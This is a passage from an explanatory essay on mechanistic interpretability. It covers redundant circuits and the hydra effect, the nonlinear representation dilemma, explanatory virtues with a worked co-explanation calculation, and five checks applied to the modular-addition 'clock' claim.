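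Redundancy is one reason this can happen. Suppose a network contains both the XOR network that counts its inputs and the one that compares them, and outputs 1 if their results add up to more than 0.5. Either part alone gives all four right answers. One team might find the counting part and claim that the network counts, while another might find the comparing part and claim that it compares. If a sceptic tests the first team's claim by removing the counting part, the network's answers stay the same because the comparing part still produces them. Researchers have seen similar compensation in language models and call it the hydra effect.

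In this imaginary case, the correct answer is that the network does both. Each team correctly described one part but wrongly thought it was the only one. A less familiar input would have shown that the comparing part does not fully explain the network. When both inputs are 0.5, the whole network and the counting part output 1, but the comparing part outputs 0.

The experiments of Méloux and colleagues show that passing the standard tests does not guarantee that an explanation is the right one, but they do not show that networks lack definite mechanisms. XOR has only four inputs, so many circuits can agree on all of them. A language model allows far more varied tests, but it also has far more possible circuits, and nobody can list them all. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) also describes two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed seemingly valid but contradictory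 mechanisms.

### Maps that can match anything

To claim that a network matches an algorithm, researchers need a map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In the XOR network the map is trivial, because the unit h2 stands for "both inputs are on". In larger networks a variable may be spread over many units, so researchers use a program to search for a map. They usually allow only linear maps, in which each variable corresponds to certain directions in activation space.

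Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's steps can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. The assumptions are roughly that different inputs lead to different activations and that some activations lead to each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then recover the input from the activations, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and translate each result into activations that make the network give the required answer.

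Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Ann". With nonlinear maps, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights at an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%. It also matched the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

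A perfect score with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence. The theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, so it doesn't undermine results obtained with them, but those results rely on the assumption that the network stores the relevant information linearly. Researchers have found that some networks store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a restricted map may miss real mechanisms and an unrestricted one finds them everywhere.

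The results from Sutter and colleagues suggest a partial solution. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect match. We could therefore include the map in the explanation's description length, so that a short algorithm that needs a map with a million parameters would no longer count as a short explanation. But they point out that there is no principled way yet to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map.

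### Whether there has to be one right explanation

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) think that part of the worry comes from mistakenly assuming there is only one correct way to divide a network into parts. Researchers often speak as if this were so when they describe finding a network's true features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real level. Similarly, a dictionary with 1,000 broad entries and one with 100,000 narrow entries might both describe a language model well, the first for getting an overview and the second for finding the cause of a particular error. Williams and colleagues recommend judging each by how well it supports understanding, prediction and control.

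This is a good reply to the complaint that sparse autoencoders of different sizes find different features. It works less well against Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. A heart can be both a pump and a collection of cells, but a calculation that only has room to count or to compare can't be doing both.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a middle position. Researchers may choose what they want to explain, what form an explanation may take and how they will measure its errors. Once they have chosen, how well an explanation does is a matter of fact. If several do equally well, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find. They can then look for experiments for which the explanations predict different results. Williams and colleagues point out that the model's behaviour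 in unusual cases, which is easy to overlook, can provide such experiments because different algorithms tend to fail in different ways.

### Explanatory virtues

Scientists in other fields often have several theories that fit the data, and they choose between them partly by the theories' other qualities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect these qualities, which they call explanatory virtues, from the philosophy of science and define them for explanations of neural networks. They regard the virtues as signs that an explanation is true, not just convenient. To qualify, an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and make predictions that could turn out to be false.

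| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the existing observations probable. |
| Precision | It allows only a narrow range of results. |
| Co-explanation | It accounts for observations together better than one at a time. |
| Unification | It would connect many possible observations, whatever they turn out to be. |
| Fruitfulness | It makes later observations probable as well. |
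| Consistency | It does not contradict itself. |
| Simplicity | It mentions few things, or has a short description. |
| Being hard to vary | Changing it makes it less accurate or more complicated. |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks. |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these, so here is an example calculation. Suppose a model has answered ten multiplication problems correctly. According to one explanation, the model has either learned long multiplication and gets every answer right, or has learned nothing and gets every answer wrong, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Each correct answer then has a probability of 1/2, and the product of the ten probabilities is 1/1,024. But the probability that all ten answers are correct is 1/2, because they all depend on whether the model has learned long multiplication. This is 512, or 2^9, times the product,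 so the co-explanation is 9 bits. An explanation that treated each answer as a separate coin toss would have a co-explanation of 0 bits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi score an explanation by subtracting its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. The explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers this score. If the same model then gets 13 × 14 wrong, a defender of the explanation could add "except for 13 × 14". But if the exception takes 15 bits to state and makes the observations only 10 bits more probable, the score falls by 5 bits. A defender who needs an exception for every failure would do better to give up the explanation.

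Ayonrinde and Jaburi think we should choose between explanations mainly by how simple, fruitful and hard to vary they are. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity and unification. They think well of compact proofs, a method in which an explanation counts as better if it reduces the work of checking a model.

The virtues are useful as a list of questions, but they do not settle every dispute. Simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can give different results. For example, "a second neural network does it" is simple if we count the things an explanation mentions, but may not be if we count that network's parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many incompatible circuits can remain even when researchers keep only the smallest accurate ones. Some of these are mirror images of each other, so researchers could not use any measure of simplicity to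 choose between them.

### Five checks on a published claim

One of the best-supported claims in the field is that a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating them around circles. The full claim is that anyone who knows school trigonometry can understand the steps this network uses to add, for all 12,769 sums, well enough to identify its method. Five checks, made in order, can assess how well the evidence supports this claim.

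1. Does the explanation predict the network's behaviour on inputs that did not suggest it? There are no further sums to try, since the researchers used them all. But the formula is far too short to have memorised the scores that it fits. For a language model, researchers should set aside some prompts and look at them only after they have written the explanation down.

2. Does changing the network have the effect that the explanation predicts? It does, as the researchers confirmed by removing the frequencies one at a time.

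3. Does the method give a different result for a network that has not learned the task? Yes. Random weights would not favour a few frequencies, and copies of the network from early in training relied on rotation much less.

4. Have the researchers ruled out rival explanations? Only in part. The Clock and the Pizza both use circles, and a good fit to the scores cannot decide between them. The evidence for circles and frequencies is strong, but the claim about how the network combines two numbers needs separate evidence from inside the hidden layer.

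5. How much of the behaviour does the explanation leave out? It misses 5% of the variation in the scores. Someone who wants to know the network's method can ignore a remainder of this size, but someone who wants a guarantee that the network never makes a mistake cannot.
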